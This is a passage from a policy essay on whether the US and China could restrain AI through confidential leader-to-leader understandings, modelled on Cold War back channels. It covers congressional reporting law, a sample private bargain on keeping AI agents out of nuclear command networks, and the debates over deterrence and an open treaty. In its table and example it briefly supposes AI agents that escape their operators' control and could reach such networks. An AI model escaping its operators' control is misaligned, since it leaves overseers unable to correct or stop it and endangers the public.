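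A change of leaders could also weaken a confidential understanding. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about seven times before the next American president takes office in January 2029. Johnson inherited Kennedy's promise about Cuba and kept it, but Carter's officials had to search old files to find out what it covered. Leaders could make the promise for six months at a time, so that it never depended on someone who had not agreed to it. But a government that expected the promise to lapse would lose little by cheating in the last month, so each side would need to be confident of renewal.

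Castro was not a party to the 1962 bargain, and he refused to admit inspectors, so its verification terms could not be carried out. Third countries could also block verification of an AI bargain. Chinese customers rent computing power in data centres abroad, and a government that hosts one might not allow two foreign powers to monitor it, especially if it learned of their agreement only afterwards. The United States and China might be able to restrain most of frontier AI alone for a year or so, if their companies lead by enough. But companies elsewhere would be free to catch up, and the two governments could not ask other countries to join a bargain they would not admit to.

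### What American law now requires

Kennedy did not have to report his promises to Congress. In 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act because it worried that presidents were using executive agreements to get round the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement within 60 days of its taking effect, unless the agreement had gone to the Senate as a treaty. The act now also requires officials to put the substance of an oral agreement in writing.

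Understandings like those over Cuba would still have escaped publication. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* describes how the president could send an agreement to only two committees, under an injunction of secrecy, if publishing it would harm national security. State Department rules did not cover non-binding commitments.

Congress closed part of this gap in 2022. The secretary of state must now also report "qualifying non-binding instruments" each month to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the two foreign affairs committees. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about it in writing. The department must also publish many of these texts, but not classified ones. The Code of Federal Regulations'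 *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) applies these rules to every agency that negotiates such agreements, so it would not matter that the Treasury leads the AI talks with China.

The law leaves two large openings:

- The duty to write down oral agreements clearly applies to binding ones. The Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit duty for non-binding ones, and the State Department's regulations do not appear to mention them.
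- The act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Some legal scholars think this may exclude a considerable number.

Robert Kennedy's spoken promise about the Jupiter missiles might therefore still go unreported today. The typed note that Kissinger gave Dobrynin in October 1970 would be harder to withhold, though a White House lawyer could argue that it only stated the American position. A private note to Beijing limiting what American companies may train would very probably have to be reported to Congress, because the factors in the State Department's regulation include importance to relations with another country and effect on the rights of Americans. The president could keep the note from the public by classifying it, but could not keep it from Congress.

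Under the law, the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI and a memorandum signed with Iran in June 2026. But that same month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made seven recommendations, including more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, is suing the department for publishing texts late or not at all, and on 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Outsiders can now sue to see a text that the law requires the department to publish, but this would be harder if they didn't know the text existed.

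The department justifies its non-binding instruments by the president's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy. That authority allows the president to make a promise to Beijing, but it does not obviously allow him to force an American company to comply with it.

### An example modelled on 1970

Suppose the two leaders wanted to keep AI agents, AI systems that act on their own, out of the computer networks that control nuclear weapons. Both have reason to want this, because an intrusion could look like preparation for a first strike. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

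Each government would publish one sentence of its own, as Moscow did through its news agency in 1970. The sentence might say that the country does not allow AI systems to interfere with the command of any state's nuclear forces. Neither leader would have to sign a joint text or explain a concession.

In private, each would hand the other an unsigned note with its own list of criteria. Dobrynin refused to be bound by the American list of 1970 partly because Moscow had not given Washington one, so an exchange of lists would remove that objection. The lists might look like this:

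| Treatment | Activity |
|---|---|
| Ruled out | Sending an AI agent into the other side's nuclear warning, command or communications networks; leaving software there for an agent to use later |
| Warn the other side within a day | An agent, whoever runs it, has escaped its operators' control and could reach such networks |
| Left out as impossible to check | Research on such agents; teaching a model to break into computers in general |
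| Accepted | Using AI to defend one's own networks |

Complaints would go through the AI incident channel. A government that found an agent in its networks would send the time, the place and some technical evidence, and ask the other government to stop the agent. That government could say the agent had malfunctioned and shut it down without admitting more, much as Kissinger let Moscow call its deployment a training exercise. To prevent repeated use of this excuse, the notes could define another such malfunction within six months as a breach. Officials would meet twice a year to revise the lists. Each government would give its successor the full file.

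This design avoids most of the difficulties with a limit on training. The victim would detect a violation on its own computers, so nobody would need inspectors, and few companies would have to know about the promise. In peacetime, the gain from cheating is modest compared with the danger of starting a nuclear crisis, so the promise could hold with much slower detection than a limit on training would need.

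The bargain has weaknesses too. Spies value these networks highly and might resist even a private limit. Intruders can disguise the source of an attack, so the channel would carry some false accusations. The defence exemption might also let a president keep the bargain from Congress, although briefing congressional leaders would make the promise more likely to survive a change of president.

Other limits suit this approach to different degrees.

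| Limit | Could the other side detect a breach? | Gain from cheating | Suited to a confidential understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any nuclear launch | Hardly | Small | Yes, though it changes little |
| Warning the other side about escaped agents | Often, afterwards | Small | Yes |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities before release | Partly, by testing the released models | Moderate | Perhaps |
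| A ceiling on the size of new data centres | Yes, from satellites | Large | No, because too many companies must know |
| A ceiling on training runs | Not reliably | Large and growing | No |
| No use of AI to design better AI | Hardly | Large and growing | No |

A confidential understanding could still help indirectly with the harder limits. The two governments could quietly agree to develop and test verification devices together without committing to a pause. If the stronger checks need two years of work, starting now would matter more than agreeing on the wording of a ceiling that nobody can enforce.

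### Deterrence, an open treaty and the case against secrecy

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It does not require trust, and it discourages the kind of training that a secret promise would do little to prevent.

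Deterrence by sabotage depends on detection as much as a promise does, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed. It also risks an attack on the wrong target. Kissinger could be wrong about a submarine tender for a few weeks without serious harm, because he had only complained about it. A government that believed its rival was a few months from decisive superiority might not wait that long before attacking. Deterrence and private understandings can work together, because a rival needs to know which projects would provoke an attack, and a government can tell it in a confidential note without issuing a public ultimatum. Kennedy, too, sent a warning and a promise through the same back channel.

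In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI will kill everyone whichever country builds it, and call for an international ban, with governments monitoring advanced chips. A secret bargain between two leaders could not enforce such a ban, because every country with enough chips would have to know the rules and accept inspection. Even someone who thinks the danger is smaller can accept that ceilings on AI training need devices in data centres and laws that bind companies, neither of which can stay secret for long. An open treaty is slow and may go unratified, as SALT II did, but there is probably no faster, secret way to impose these limits.

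The democratic objection applies even to a secret promise that works. When Congress extended the Case Act, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that accountability to Congress and transparency to the public were "essential to our democracy". Kennedy gave away missiles of little military use and replaced them within weeks, but leaders who secretly slowed AI would be deciding which medicines to delay and which jobs to prolong without telling the people affected. They might also exempt their own armies and intelligence services, and voters could not object to an exemption they did not know about.

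The usual defence of secrecy, that leaders need privacy to bargain and voters can judge the result, justifies secret talks much better than secret terms. In 1970 the public knew that Moscow had denied building a base, and learned the main limit on submarines within three months, while the detailed criteria stayed private. Publishing the main limit but keeping the criteria private would also be defensible for nuclear networks, because the criteria could show an attacker which intrusions the two governments could not detect. Little secrecy would be defensible for a limit on what companies may build, because the companies would need to know the terms to obey them.
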